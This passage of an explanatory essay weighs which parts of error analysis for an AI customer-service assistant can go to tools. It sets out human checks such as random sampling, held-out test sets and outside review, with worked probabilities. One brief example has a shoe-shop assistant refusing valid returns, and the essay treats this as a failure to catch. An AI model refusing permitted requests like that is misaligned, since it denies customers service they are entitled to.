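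These reasons support having tools do some of the reading more strongly than they support letting a tool set the categories, tests and pass marks without an outside check. When Mythos 5 found omissions in the draft system card, it could compare the draft with internal discussions. Anthropic found the missing transcripts while assembling files for a different purpose. In both cases a separate source of information helped, and either a person or a model could have used it.

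### Dividing the work

On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar would let a language model propose categories after a person has read and annotated 30 to 50 traces, suggest which categories apply to each new trace, and draft changes to prompts. They would also let it look for patterns in labelled data, such as complaints about lag that triple at busy times. A model can find that pattern only if someone has already made lag a category.

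Husain and Shankar would keep four jobs for people: reading the first traces, approving the categories, checking every label used to test an LLM judge, and finding root causes. The case for the first three is good because mistakes there affect all the later results. The case for the fourth is more debatable. Their example is a bug that appears only when users paste data from Excel. If the traces record where the data came from, a tool that compares thousands of them may find the pattern before a person does. Otherwise, someone probably has to talk to the users.

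People should also set the pass marks, because these depend on how much harm a failure does. A shop might accept that 5% of replies are too long but not that 5% of refunds go to the wrong card. For this reason, one EvalGen participant wanted to set a different tolerance for each criterion, but the tool allowed only one for the whole set.

### What the safeguards cost

These are rough estimates of what the shoe shop would spend to check a tool it uses for error analysis:

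| Safeguard | Cost | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what the tool dismissed or couldn't group | Under an hour a week | Rare failures and wrongly dismissed complaints | Failures the tool never recognised |
| Reading 100 random conversations | An hour or two a week | Common failures that have no category | Rare failures |
| A test set that people write from policies and complaints | Several days, plus updates | Repairs that harm other customers | Needs that nobody wrote down |
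| Review by outsiders | Weeks of specialist work | Assumptions that everyone at the shop shares | Anything the reviewers have no access to |

The random sample gives good value. In the closed-loop example, 80 of the 5,000 daily conversations originally contain a failure that the tool doesn't recognise, or 1.6%. The chance that a random sample of 100 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.016)^100 = 0.80

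After the third repair, the rate is 2.6% and the chance is 93%. The sample has to include conversations the tool passed, because all of these failures are among them. The reader should also read the conversations before seeing the tool's verdicts, which could influence their own.

One sample of 100 is enough to discover that the assistant refuses valid returns, but not to measure whether refusals are increasing, because the expected number of unrecognised failures in it rises only from 1.6 to 2.6. The test set that people write is better for measuring the change. If it includes 100 valid returns, the shop can run every new version on the same cases and see that the third repair made the assistant worse. The shop should keep these cases away from the tool, as with any held-out set.

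Neither safeguard works well for rare, serious failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations, someone would have to read about 3,000 conversations, which would take roughly 30 hours if the traces are short. It makes more sense for a person to describe the unacceptable behavior and have tools search every conversation for it. The shop can test the search by planting a few known examples in the logs and counting how many it finds.
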